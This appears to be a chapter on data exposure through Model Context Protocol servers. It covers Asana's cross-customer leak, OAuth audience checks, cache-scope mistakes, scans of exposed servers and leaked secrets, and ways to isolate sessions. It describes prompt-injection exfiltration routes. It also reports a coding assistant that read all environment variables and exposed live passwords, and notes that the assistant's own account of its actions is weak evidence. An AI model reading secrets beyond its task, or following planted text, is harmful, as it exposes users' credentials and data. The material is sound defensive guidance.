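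Row policies can also lead to wrong answers. If the agent queries a forbidden column, it gets an error that it can report, but forbidden rows are silently left out. If a user asks how many orders the shop took this year, the agent might count the 200 it can see and give that as the total. The PostgreSQL documentation describes the same problem with backups, and PostgreSQL has a setting that produces an error when a policy would remove rows. That setting wouldn't help here because every query the agent made on the table would fail. The administrator can at least give the view an accurate name, such as `unfinished_orders`, and state in the query tool's description that completed orders are missing.

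## Asana and open servers: data returned to the wrong caller

Restricting a database account works well when one agent uses it. A company that runs an MCP server for thousands of customers must also determine, for each request, whose data the caller may see. In June 2025, the project management software company Asana discovered that a bug in its MCP server could expose one customer's data to another customer's users.

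### What happened at Asana

The server was an optional feature that let assistants such as ChatGPT search a company's projects and manage its tasks. Asana's documentation page *MCP Server* calls it an experimental beta and warns of bugs. The dates below come from the security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, and from a copy of Asana's status page in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

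| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Asana releases the server, apparently with the bug already in it |
| 4 June | Asana finds the bug and, according to its notice, takes the server down |
| 5 June | The status page announces "maintenance" |
| 16 June | Asana notifies customers, and the status page mentions a bug |
| 17 June | The server comes back |

The bug was therefore live for about five weeks, and customers waited another 12 days to hear about it.

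Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That is less than 1% of its more than 130,000 paying customers. But Asana notified every customer that had at least one user of the server, so the figure probably counts companies whose data the bug could have exposed. UpGuard reports no indication that anyone viewed another company's data.

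The data could include task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files, according to the security vendor Nudge Security. Asana said the exposure was limited by the MCP user's permissions, but the published reports don't make clear which user this means. If it means the person whose data leaked, a company that had connected an account with access to two projects would have exposed only those two. If it means the person who received the data, restrictions on the victim's account may not have limited what leaked.

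A server can return one company's data to another even when there is no attacker and the model hasn't been misled. For example, someone asks an assistant for overdue tasks, the assistant sends an ordinary request, and the server returns another company's tasks. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, and neither would an approval dialog, because there is nothing wrong with the request.

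This is arguably an ordinary web bug, since any online service with more than one customer can have it. Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, raised the possibility of old risks in a new form. But an AI host makes the mistake harder to notice and clean up. A stranger's project would look odd on a web page, but a model might blend its tasks into a weekly summary. Asana asked customers to review what they had recently accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs. By then, copies could also be in conversation histories and with the model provider.

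Asana fixed the code and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect the server themselves. It also let them request logs to check for possible exposure. According to Lyons, Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. In *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), SANS NewsBites editor Lee Neely attributed the flaw to incomplete access control enforcement, which is a broad explanation.

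### What a server has to check on every read

MCP's authorization rules for remote servers build on OAuth, a standard that lets an application use somebody's account with a token instead of their password. The user logs in at an authorization server, which issues an access token, and the client sends that token to the MCP server with its requests. Before returning private data, the MCP server needs to answer three questions:

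1. Who is asking? The server verifies the token and takes the user's identity from it, never from a name or customer number elsewhere in the request.
2. Which server is the token for? This is the token's audience.
3. May this person read this particular item?

The second question is the least obvious, but the bank and weather servers from the earlier demonstration can illustrate it. If both run remotely and use the same login service, a user who logs in to the weather server gives its operator a genuine token in the user's name. If the bank server checks only that tokens are genuine, the operator can send it that token and read the user's balance.

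To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to name the intended server in the `resource` parameter when they request a token (`resource` is OAuth's word for the server, unrelated to MCP's resources). MCP servers must refuse any token that the authorization server didn't issue for them. Clients must send the parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it, but it ties the token to one server only if the authorization server does.

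A valid token for the right server still doesn't settle the third question. Suppose an online service tracks orders for many bookshops and keeps them in one table. These two queries look up the same order:

```sql
-- Finds the order for anyone who knows its number
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_no = 5012;

-- Finds it only if it belongs to the caller's shop
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_no = 5012 AND shop_id = :caller_shop;
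```

The service must fill in `:caller_shop` from the verified token. If the model supplies it as a tool argument, the second query protects no more than the first.

A developer who tests with one shop's data will get the same result from both queries, so the missing condition is easy to overlook. A better test uses two accounts at different shops. The tester lists everything the first account can see, then requests each item while logged in as the second. Every request for private data should fail, preferably with the same error the server returns for an order that doesn't exist.

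### The confused deputy

The order service in this example serves every shop, so it logs in to its database with an account that can read all their orders. If shop A's owner requests shop B's order, the database checks only the service account's permissions and returns the row. A program that uses its own wider authority on behalf of a caller who lacks that authority is called a confused deputy.

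Every permission in this example is correct. The service needs access to all the orders, and the owner of shop A has a valid login. The mistake is that the service answers using its own permissions and never checks the caller's. Asana's bug may have been the same kind of mistake, but the published accounts are too vague to tell.

The ownership condition in the second query fixes this example, but developers have to remember it in every query. Alternatively, the service can set the current shop in Postgres and use a row-level security policy to filter the rows. A forgotten condition then no longer exposes another shop's orders, as long as the policy applies to the service's database account. The service must set the shop again for each request, because a reused database connection could still have the previous caller's shop set.

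When the data is in another company's service, the specification forbids the MCP server from forwarding the caller's own token to that service, a practice it calls token passthrough. That token was issued for the MCP server, so the other service could accept it only by skipping the audience check, which confirms that a token was issued for the service receiving it. The MCP server should instead obtain a separate token for the other service, with access limited to what the caller may see.

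### Lists that depend on the caller

Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a resource list may depend on the authorization sent with the request, but not on the connection. A server can therefore give two shops different lists, but it should give each shop the same list on every connection unless that shop's resources or permissions change.

This matters when several people share a connection. A company might route its employees' assistants through a gateway, a program that passes many users' requests to a server. If the server identifies the first user and treats every later request on the connection as coming from that person, the second user gets the first user's list. GitHub's lockdown filter had a similar bug.

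The list also must not change as a side effect of earlier requests, so a server can't offer a "switch to shop B" tool that alters what the next list request returns. If the server instead gives the model an identifier to pass back, it must check that the caller is allowed to use the identifier it receives, because the model could have taken one from somebody else's document.

As with resource templates, leaving an item off the list doesn't stop anyone from requesting it by its address, so the server still has to check ownership when it receives a `resources/read` request.

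### What a wrong cache mark can leak

The same revision requires servers to mark the results of six operations, including listing and reading resources, as public or private for caching. McCaffrey (2026) proposed the cache fields in *TTL for List Results*, mainly to reduce the number of requests, because many clients and servers have trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that change notifications need.

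According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), "public" means a result contains no user-specific data, so any client or shared gateway may store it and serve it to any user. Caches must not share a private result between different access tokens.

A cache finds a stored result by the request's method and parameters, such as the address of a resource. The caller's identity isn't part of this key, which is a problem for addresses like `orders://overdue` that mean something different for each caller. The mistake is easy to make in the official Python library, where one setting covers every resource on a server. In this invented example, the functions that load the data are left out:

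```python
from mcp.server import CacheHint, MCPServer

mcp = MCPServer(
    "Orders",
    cache_hints={
        "resources/read": CacheHint(ttl_ms=300_000, scope="public"),
    },
)

@mcp.resource("orders://postage-rates")   # the same for every shop
def postage_rates() -> str:
    return load_rates()

@mcp.resource("orders://overdue")         # different for every shop
def overdue() -> str:
    return load_overdue_for_caller()
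```

The developer probably had the postage rates in mind and added the overdue orders later. With a gateway that shares public results, the following can happen:

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Shop A reads `orders://overdue` | The server checks the token and returns A's orders; the gateway keeps a copy for five minutes |
| 9:02 | Shop B reads the same address with its own token | The gateway returns A's orders |
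| 9:06 | Shop B tries again | The copy has expired, so the server returns B's orders |

Even a perfect access check on the server would not prevent this, because the 9:02 request never reaches the server. For the same reason, the server's log shows nothing unusual. The problem may have disappeared by the time someone at shop B reports it.

The Python library's defaults are safe. It marks every result private and already out of date unless the developer changes those settings. Its client also keeps public results separate for each user unless the operator turns on sharing. The Model Context Protocol documentation for the library calls the mark "a label, not a lock". Private is the better choice when in doubt, because marking shared data private by mistake only causes some extra requests.

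Lists need the same care. The specification's example marks a list of project files "public" and the contents of a file "private". If a developer copies that pattern for a list that varies by caller, one customer could see another's file names, and a name like `redundancies-march.xlsx` can itself be sensitive. The caching rules recommend "private" for such lists.

It's less clear what a client should assume when an older server sends no mark. McCaffrey made the field required because older servers have no safe default, but according to a comment in the same proposal, a missing mark means public. The Python library treats a missing mark as private.

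The caching page also says that servers must apply appropriate access controls to each primitive and must not rely on the cache mark alone. Developers could easily miss this rule, which is stricter than the resources page, where access controls are only recommended. "Appropriate" leaves some room for interpretation, but a server that returns private orders without checking the caller would be hard to defend under this rule.

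### Servers that answer strangers

Asana's server returned data to people with accounts, but some servers respond to anyone who finds them. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for such servers and tested them for weaknesses.

Padilla collected candidate addresses from 11 sources, including public logs of web certificates, software package registries, MCP catalogues and internet-wide scanners. He sent each address MCP's opening message and counted the server as confirmed if it gave a valid reply. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, he found 640 different servers. He ran his full set of tests on 414 of them. The others rejected every probe, gave malformed replies or had gone offline.

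The tests look for signs of a weakness, such as an unusually large or slow response, and can raise false alarms. Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. Nineteen were public when he wrote the paper. He worked alone, and nobody has independently checked the other 49.

Of the 414 servers tested in the paper, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth authentication. Padilla's discussion calls these servers "unauthenticated", but his data don't establish that, because a server without OAuth can still require an API key or a fixed access token. In the one round where he counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, he found 106 out of 464 (22.8%). The two percentages describe different groups of servers, so the gap between them isn't exact. Some of the fixed tokens were empty or predictable, so they gave little more protection than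 no login.

The way Padilla selected servers probably also raises the 91.8%, because he excluded servers that answered his first message with an authentication error, as a server that requires OAuth from the start would. He acknowledges that the servers he couldn't test may differ from those he tested and that he can't estimate the bias. The sample also leaves out servers that run on users' own computers, which may be the majority of servers.

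Authorization is optional in MCP, and some servers may not need a login. A server that returns train times or a public library's catalogue has no private data to protect, and a login would only inconvenience its users. The 91.8% figure therefore shows that OAuth was rare among servers that answered unknown clients, but not how many of those servers exposed private data. OAuth also wouldn't guarantee that a server checks who owns each item.

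A server that can't identify its callers can't check ownership either, so it is safe only if everything a caller could make it reach is fit for the public. Epwforge, one of Padilla's published cases, is a document-processing server with a tool that fetched any web address the caller supplied. The caller could point it at an internal address where the cloud provider provides settings and credentials to its own machines. Outsiders can't reach that address, but the server could try on their behalf, so it is another confused deputy.

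The evidence in that case was a response time of 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Padilla concludes that the credentials were accessible, but he didn't retrieve any, and a long delay could also mean the server tried the address and got no answer. The developer limited the tool to a list of approved sites, which is the right fix either way.

Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no login, which is a stronger reason for concern. Someone who can run commands on a server can usually read whatever its process can read. The count relies largely on the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and a few servers with many such tools could account for much of it. Some of the tools may run in disposable environments that contain nothing of value. Still, there are far fewer harmless reasons to let strangers run commands than to give them public information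 such as train times.

Padilla recommends that MCP's software libraries turn on OAuth by default for networked servers, so that developers have to switch it off deliberately. A developer serving a public timetable would need one line of configuration to do so. For someone who put a private database online while experimenting, the default could prevent the exposure altogether. It would not have protected Asana's customers, because the people who could have seen their data were already legitimate users.

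## A scan of 10,655 servers: secrets returned without an attack

A server that checks every caller correctly can still disclose information the caller's model doesn't need, such as the password the server uses to log in to its own database. In 2026, a research team used a program called MCPPrivacyDetector to scan the source code of 10,655 MCP servers for such disclosures. The program flagged more than one server in ten.

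The team's central observation is that code that leaks data often doesn't appear to send it anywhere. Someone checking an ordinary program for leaks would search for requests to outside addresses. In an MCP server, a password or a customer's phone number can leak when a tool's function returns it, logs it or includes it in an error message, all of which the developer may think of as local operations.

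### A password in an error message

Suppose the bookshop's server has a tool that counts orders, and the function behind it begins like this:

```python
url = os.environ["DATABASE_URL"]
try:
    db = connect(url)
except ConnectionError:
    raise ToolError(f"Cannot connect to {url}")
```

The environment variable holds the database address `postgresql://shop:plum-tart@db.internal/orders`, where `shop` is the account and `plum-tart` is its password. Line 5 never runs while the database is up, so the developer's tests will probably pass. If the database goes down for a minute, the tool call fails and the server returns the address, including the password.

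The error will usually reach the model. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts should give the model any tool execution error so that it can correct its mistake and try again.

Some software libraries make this leak easier than others. The TypeScript library sends the model the message of almost any exception in a tool function, according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*. If the database software puts the address in its own error message, the password leaks even without line 5. The Python library passes on only messages that the developer raises as a `ToolError`, as in the example. For any other exception, it sends the model only a notice that the call failed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*.

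When a resource read fails, the host receives a protocol error. According to the TypeScript documentation, the model never sees these errors, but the specification allows hosts to pass them on. The TypeScript library includes the exception's message in the error, so that message can reach the model. After a crash, the Model Context Protocol library for Python gives only the resource's address.

### How taint analysis finds the leak

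Taint analysis traces a value through a program from the place where it enters, called the source, to a place where it could get out, called the sink. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, define a flow as data that moves from a source to a sink without passing a sanitizer, which is code that removes or masks the dangerous part. In the bookshop's code, the analysis would go like this:

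1. Line 1 reads a secret, so the analysis marks `url` as tainted.
2. Line 3 passes `url` to the database, which needs it, so this is not a leak.
3. Line 5 builds a new string from `url`, so that string is tainted too.
4. The string becomes an error message without passing a sanitizer, so the analysis reports a leak.

MCPPrivacyDetector does this for thousands of servers in five programming languages. It first uses the code-analysis tool CodeQL to turn each server's code into a database of variables, function calls, assignments and return statements, so that all five languages have a common form. Six rules then pick out possible sources and sinks, largely by name. For example, they treat a variable called `api_key` as sensitive, as well as a file called `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

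A filter then removes matches that only look sensitive, such as `tokens_used`, which is a count. It also discards values wrapped in certain functions. That makes sense for `len(password)`, which gives only the length, but the filter also discards `str(password)`, which is still the password. Finally, the program follows the remaining values through assignments, function arguments and object fields, and reports those with a complete path to a sink.

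The detector could easily miss the bookshop's leak because the variable is called `url`, which doesn't suggest a secret, and none of the six rules specifically covers error messages. The scan therefore can't show how common leaks through error messages are, although the team names them as one of the three routes.

### Mostly log messages

The team reports how many servers matched each rule. A server can match several.

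| What the rule looks for | Servers | Share of 10,655 |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials printed or logged | 1,110 | 10.4% |
| Personal details printed or logged | 628 | 5.9% |
| Secrets written into the source code | 293 | 2.7% |
| Sensitive values sent to a tool result or web request | 43 | 0.4% |
| Sensitive files opened and read | 18 | 0.2% |
| Contents of sensitive files sent to a tool result or web request | 10 | 0.1% |

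The detector flagged about 1,360 of the roughly 10,250 servers in the breakdown by catalogue, or 13%. The rate ranged from 8.8% in Glama's catalogue to 18.1% in the MCP project's own. It was above 10% for all five languages and highest for Java, at 19.1%.

Most of these findings involve logs. At most 53 servers (0.5%) had a traced path to a tool result or a web request, and some of those paths may be harmless. One of the team's three example leaks is a server that puts its Brave search key in the header of its web requests. If those requests go to Brave, the server is using the key as intended, and the model never sees it.

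A log message from an MCP server doesn't necessarily reach the model either. A local server normally writes its log to a separate output stream, and the host controls what happens to it. MCP also had a feature for sending log messages to the host, which could display or save them. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) prohibits credentials and personal details in these messages, and the July 2026 revision deprecates the feature. A password in a log file is a less direct disclosure than one in a tool result, but it is still a problem because logs get copied to monitoring services and a coding agent may read them while debugging.

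The rules mention tool results but not resource contents. A server that exposes a password only through `resources/read` could therefore count as clean.

### Manual checks and test runs

To check the detector, the team examined 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed leaks in 192. The detector's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, was therefore 96%, or roughly 92% to 98% after allowing for sampling error.

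The team also says it saw no false negatives (leaks the detector missed), but its sample contained only flagged servers, so it couldn't have included any. Measuring the detector's recall, the share of all real leaks that it finds, requires checking servers it didn't flag as well. There were roughly 9,000 of those, so if 2% had a leak, the scan would have missed about 180 leaky servers.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of check on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent runs on the user's computer. They scanned 48,682 skills and found 433 in which a credential seemed to reach a print statement. They read all 433 and confirmed 22 real leaks (5.1%). The others printed things like a file path, the name of a credential or a masked preview. The researchers also sampled 100 of 2,075 weaker matches and found six leaks, which suggests about 125 among all 2,075.

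Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 96% and 5%. Li and colleagues counted a case only if a real secret value reached the output, whereas the MCP team counted the Brave key. The 13% is therefore better read as the share of servers that handle sensitive values carelessly than as the share that give secrets to models.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can't determine how many do, because it can't show whether a debug message is switched on, whether a variable holds a live password, or what a particular host does with the output. Many exposed secrets may no longer work. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages but verified only 2,117 (9%) as valid.

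Running the code gives better evidence. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 17,022 skills and ran 3,156 suspicious ones in Claude Code with fake credentials. Each fake credential carried a unique marker that linked any leak to its skill. The study confirmed 437 skills with leaks caused by carelessness and 83 malicious skills.

Of the 437 careless skills, 200 showed signs of a leak in at least two of three ordinary runs, with no attacker involved. The other 237 showed them mainly when the researchers planted hostile text in the content the skill processed. Printing and logging caused 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills (73.5%). Agents capture whatever a skill's script prints and put it in the context, so a forgotten debugging line that prints a secret exposes it to the model. One skill printed the tokens for a user's Google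 account this way.

### An agent that read whole configuration files

An agent can also bring secrets into the context by reading more of a file than it needs. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that, in ten sessions, read entire configuration files containing production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. During a routine code review, the assistant couldn't find a configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords.

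The case seems to be vendor evidence, since the article's tags name NordLayer, a network security company, and its product AI Scout. The account also relies partly on the assistant's admission, which is weak evidence because a model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of what it did. A record of the files it opened would be more convincing.

A test Kevin Roleke ran for his personal blog makes this behaviour easy to believe. He planted realistic secrets in six software projects and asked several coding agents to look around the code and help with setup. Every agent exposed at least one secret in every project, on every run. In one project, Canvas, the agents exposed only one secret on average, perhaps because its secrets were spread across several files instead of stored in a single `.env`.

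MCP creates more of these files. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a report for the identity-software vendor Okta, describes how hosts pass credentials to local servers from a configuration file, often in plain text. By default, any user of the computer could read the configuration files for Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. An agent that opens one to find out why a server won't start may also read the keys for every other server.

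### Returning only named fields

The simplest repair is for the server to list the fields it will return. These two lines show the difference for one of the bookshop's orders:

```python
# Every column, including any added later
return dict(order)

# Three named fields
return {k: order[k] for k in ("order_no", "status", "due_on")}
```

If someone adds a column for payment tokens next year, the first version will start returning them and the second won't. Limiting which columns the database account can read provides the same protection, even if a developer forgets to select specific fields.

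An MCP tool can also declare an output schema, which describes the structure of its results. The server must follow the schema, and the host should check that it does. Unwanted fields can still pass this check, because a schema allows extra fields unless the developer explicitly forbids them. The specification also recommends returning a second copy of the result as plain text, which the schema check doesn't cover. The server should therefore remove unwanted fields before it builds either version.

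The same approach works for configuration files. An agent helping with setup usually needs to know which settings exist and which are missing, so a tool could return just the names, each marked "set" or "not set". But a coding agent that can run commands could bypass the tool and open the file directly, so the passwords have to be stored somewhere the agent's account can't read.

### Replacing secrets with references

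A developer can replace the password in the file with a name, such as `orders-db`, and store the password in a vault, a program that releases secrets only to approved accounts. When the agent calls the order tool, the server uses that name to get the password from the vault, logs in to the database and returns the result. The model may read the name and repeat it in a public message, but nobody can log in with it.

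This requires the server and the agent to run under different accounts, or at least for the vault to distinguish between them. Otherwise the agent could request secrets directly from the vault.

The agent can still use the reference for anything the server allows, so the server has to check the caller's permission, as with any identifier the model passes back. The server also has to set in advance where each secret can be sent. If a tool accepts both a web address and the name of a secret to send there, planted text could lead the model to supply an attacker's address. The server would then send the real password to the attacker without the model ever seeing it.

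Not every server supports references. Winterford and colleagues found that some MCP setups worked only if the credential was stored in plain text in the configuration file. They contrast these with the server from Auth0, an Okta product, which keeps its credentials in the Mac's built-in keychain by default.

### Writing neutral error messages

The bookshop's error can be useful without the address:

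```python
except ConnectionError:
    log.error("Order database unreachable (ref 7f3a)")
    raise ToolError("Order database unavailable. Try later (ref 7f3a).")
```

The model now has no reason to change its request, because that won't help. A real server would generate a reference number for each failure, which the developer could use to find the matching log entry. That entry also leaves out the address, since other people and programs may read the log.

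Not every error should be this vague. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal to change the specification, argues that models complete more tasks, with fewer retries, when errors explain what was wrong with the input. If the model supplies a date in the wrong format, the error message should include the expected format. Servers can keep the vague messages for internal failures, which the model can't fix anyway.

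Even a specific message can disclose too much. In an example from the TypeScript documentation, a request for an unknown note returns the identifiers of all existing notes. That is helpful when the notes all belong to one person, but on a server with many customers it could reveal the identifiers of other customers' notes.

### What redaction misses

Redaction replaces anything that looks like a secret just before the text leaves the server. It is worth having because developers forget things, but it misses secrets it doesn't recognise.

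A study by Apiiro, which sells application security, measured how often scanners fail to recognize secrets. When a Claude Code user chose "don't ask again" for a command, the program could save the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. Many developers then published that file by accident. Apiiro found 1,122 public copies with at least one real secret and ran two widely used scanners on them, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Gitleaks flagged 564 of the files and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 907 (81%) and missed 215. The true miss rate could be higher, because the count excludes any secrets Apiiro also missed.

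The scanners look for known key formats and long random strings, as Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains. But a password typed into a command can be an ordinary word, such as `plum-tart`. The scanners would probably miss it because it has no special prefix and doesn't look random.

Unlike a general scanner, a server can search for its own passwords as exact strings. This would catch `plum-tart` in the error message but miss a password that appears in another form. If the password were `plum@tart`, for instance, the database address would contain `plum%40tart`. Exact matching also can't find secrets other than the server's own, such as a key that a customer pasted into a support ticket.

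Personal details are even harder to filter out. An email address has a recognisable format, but a filter could mistake the name of a customer called Rose Field for part of a gardening book's title, and a note about someone's illness may contain no name or number. A stricter filter would remove more personal details, but also book titles and other text that the agent needs.

Redaction also has to happen before the text reaches the host, because deleting a password from the conversation doesn't remove copies already made elsewhere. Published code has the same problem. Chen and colleagues found that after the owners of 107 code repositories removed exposed credentials, the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. The owner of a leaked password should therefore replace it, as with Langflow's signing key.

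## Deciding which servers may read which stores

Returning fewer fields limits what one server discloses, but another server in the same session could still pass those fields to a stranger. Somebody therefore has to decide which servers run together and what each one may read. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes protecting military and intelligence systems, published guidance for organisations that use MCP. Four recommendations in the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concern this decision:

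- Group tools and models by the classification of the data they handle, so that publicly available tools work with public data.
- Separate the tools that reach sensitive data, such as health or financial records, and control access to them explicitly.
- Deny each server, while it runs, any file system, data file or internal network that it doesn't need.
- Send outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses and access methods, or through software that looks for sensitive data on its way out.

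The classification has to follow what a server does now, because its use can change. In one of the NSA's examples, a developer deploys a simple weather server without restrictions, and somebody later uses it to process sensitive information about people at a location.

### A procedure in four steps

The NSA leaves the method to each organisation. A small company could apply the principles like this:

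1. List every store that an agent could read, including easily forgotten ones such as logs, backups and the folders where agents save their own results.
2. Classify each store by asking whether its disclosure would cause harm and whether outsiders can write to it.
3. For each server, write down which stores its credential can read and which outbound channels it provides.
4. Choose which servers may share a session, keeping sensitive stores away from outbound channels wherever possible.

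Step 3 should record what the credential allows rather than what the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools, but a classic token with the `repo` scope gives it about 40, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. The entry for this server should therefore be "all repositories", even if nobody plans to use more than one.

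### The readable stores of a session

A session here means one conversation in a host, together with the servers connected to it. For the developer's three servers at the start, the readable stores were F ∪ D ∪ M. In general, if server i can read the set of stores Ri, they are

R = R1 ∪ R2 ∪ … ∪ Rn

Shen and colleagues write that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all the loaded tools.

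The union has to include every server connected since the conversation began, because disconnecting a server doesn't remove what the model has already read. Parkinson and colleagues apply the same rule in their proposal, where a session ends only when the agent's context is gone.

### From nine routes to one

Suppose the bookshop's agent uses five servers:

| Server | Sensitive store it reads | Outbound channel |
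|---|---|---|
| Database | Customer orders | – |
| Files | Staff contracts and payroll | – |
| Mail | The shop's mailbox | Sending mail |
| Web | – | Requesting pages, since an address can carry data |
| Issue tracker | – | Posting on a public tracker |

Each pair of a sensitive store and an outbound channel in the same session creates a route, so a session with s stores and c channels has s × c routes. A session with all five servers has 3 × 3 = 9 routes. Payroll data, for example, could leave in an email, a web address or a public issue.

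The owner could instead use three separate sessions:

| Session | Sensitive stores | Outbound channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back office (database, files) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Public (web, issue tracker) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mail | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This leaves one route, although the shop still has all five servers with the same permissions. The formula also gives the number of routes that a later exception would add. For example, connecting the web server to the back office for a single search adds two, one for each sensitive store there.

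The remaining route is bad because a mail server that can both read and send mail meets all three of Willison's conditions by itself. The owner could limit the server to writing drafts, then send them from an ordinary mail program. That would remove the automatic route but help only if the owner read each draft before sending it.

The zero for the back office also depends on some details:

- The database account must not be able to write anywhere that outsiders can read. In the Supabase demonstration, the tokens left through a support ticket in the same database.
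- The files folder must not synchronise with a supplier's or customer's computer.
- The host must not load images from web addresses in the model's replies, because the model could put data in such an address. This channel doesn't appear in any server's list of tools.

Planted text can still reach the back office, for instance in a customer's order note. It could make the agent give a wrong answer, but the agent would have no tool for sending the payroll to anyone.

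The count gives every route equal weight, but a route that could expose the payroll matters more than one that could expose a list of opening hours. An owner comparing two arrangements should therefore also look at what each remaining route could disclose.

### Data that arrives without a server

The union R limits only what enters the context through the connected servers. It doesn't cover pasted text, attachments or anything a host's memory brings in from earlier conversations. A coding agent often has built-in tools for opening files and running commands, in which case everything the user's account can read also belongs in the list of readable stores.

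Exposure through shared files is harder to spot. Suppose the back-office agent saves a summary of late orders, with customers' names, in the `reports` folder. The shop then gives the public session a server that reads `reports`, because the opening hours are also stored there. Customers' names can now reach the public issue tracker, although no session has access to both the database and the tracker.

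To find such paths, the administrator has to label a folder sensitive whenever a session can both read a sensitive store and write to that folder. Each new label may affect other sessions, so the administrator repeats the check until no labels change. Computer systems for classified material have long had a similar rule, "no write down", which forbids a program that handles secrets from writing to a less secret place.

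In this example, `reports` becomes a sensitive store and the public session has 1 × 2 = 2 routes. The number returns to zero if the opening hours are moved to a folder that the back office can't write to and the public session gets access to only that folder.

### Where each limit takes effect

A written policy that keeps payroll out of a session does nothing until some program refuses the request. Several programs can do this:

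| Limit | What refuses the request | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Server's credential | The database, mail service or operating system | Other credentials within the agent's reach |
| Scopes on a token | The MCP server | Broad first requests, added scopes, a wider credential behind the server |
| Host settings | The host | Users who can change the settings, built-in tools |
| Gateway rules | A gateway between hosts and servers | Servers that don't use the gateway, requests the rules don't cover |
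| Outgoing filter | The network | Permitted sites where an attacker can also read |

The server's credential is usually the most dependable limit because it applies no matter what the model or the host does. Database roles and restricted operating-system accounts both work this way.

Local servers that exchange messages with the host through standard input and output need particular care. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) states that they should take their credentials from their environment instead of using MCP's OAuth process. OAuth scopes on the connection therefore don't limit them.

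The NSA advises preferring a local server for private data, which keeps the data off another company's machines. But on an ordinary laptop, a local server can read everything the user can, so the advice makes more sense if the server runs in a sandbox. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, IBM and Anthropic, recommends sandboxing all servers that access files or run commands.

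An outgoing filter is most useful for the back office, where it can block all traffic except the connections that the host, the database and the model provider need. The session then can't send data to arbitrary addresses, even if the agent can run commands. Permitting a whole site such as GitHub would let an attacker receive data through an account there. Permitting only requests that fetch pages isn't enough either. The NSA is right to ask for specific addresses as well as access methods.

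### Scopes and requests for more of them

When a client first connects to a remote server that uses OAuth, the server should specify which scopes the client needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope in the server's published `scopes_supported` list. MCP's designers intended that list to contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic use. If a developer includes every scope there, new clients may request all of them.

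A token can also turn out to be too narrow later. Suppose the bookshop's agent has permission to read orders and the owner asks about the staff rota. The server's reply would include these lines (the example leaves out the address of the server's metadata):

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="staff:read"
```

The client then requests a new token with the union of its earlier scopes and the new one. Over a few days, this can happen:

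| What the owner asks | Scope the server requires | Scopes the client then requests |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders are late? | `orders:read` | `orders:read` |
| Who is working on Friday? | `staff:read` | `orders:read`, `staff:read` |
| Mark order 5012 as sent | `orders:write` | `orders:read`, `staff:read`, `orders:write` |

Without the union, a token would carry only the newest scope, and the earlier tasks would break. But the specification has no step for giving a scope back, so the next question about late orders may go out with a token that can also read staff records and change orders. Servers can also accumulate unneeded scopes. Shen and colleagues describe updates that request scopes for new features, while nobody removes the scopes of discontinued ones.

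An administrator who wants to keep `staff:read` out of the mail session should set that limit at the authorization server, which can refuse the request. Relying on the user to refuse is weaker because, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, OAuth records consent only once, when the user grants access, and the agent may still be acting on it hundreds of calls later.

Poor host support for adding permissions gives users another reason to grant too much access. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report from February, describes a user of Cursor 2.4.21 who had to log out completely and repeat the consent process to add one scope. This is a single report about one version, but a user who faces that process will probably grant everything the first time.

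Scopes on the client's token also don't limit the server's access to other services. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that about 68% of the OAuth-enabled servers in a sample of 119 used a second authorization to reach services behind them. A user might give the host a narrow token for the MCP server and then, on the next screen, give the server access to a whole account. A bug in the server could expose everything in that account.

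Many servers have no OAuth scopes to limit, since OAuth was rare among those that Padilla tested.

### Host settings

The host puts the context together, so it's the natural place to control which servers share a session. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that most hosts gave users no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe subset of tools, and that almost all enabled new tools automatically when a server added them. An approved server could therefore gain access to another store without anyone reviewing the change. The NSA raises the same concern about servers that users already trust.

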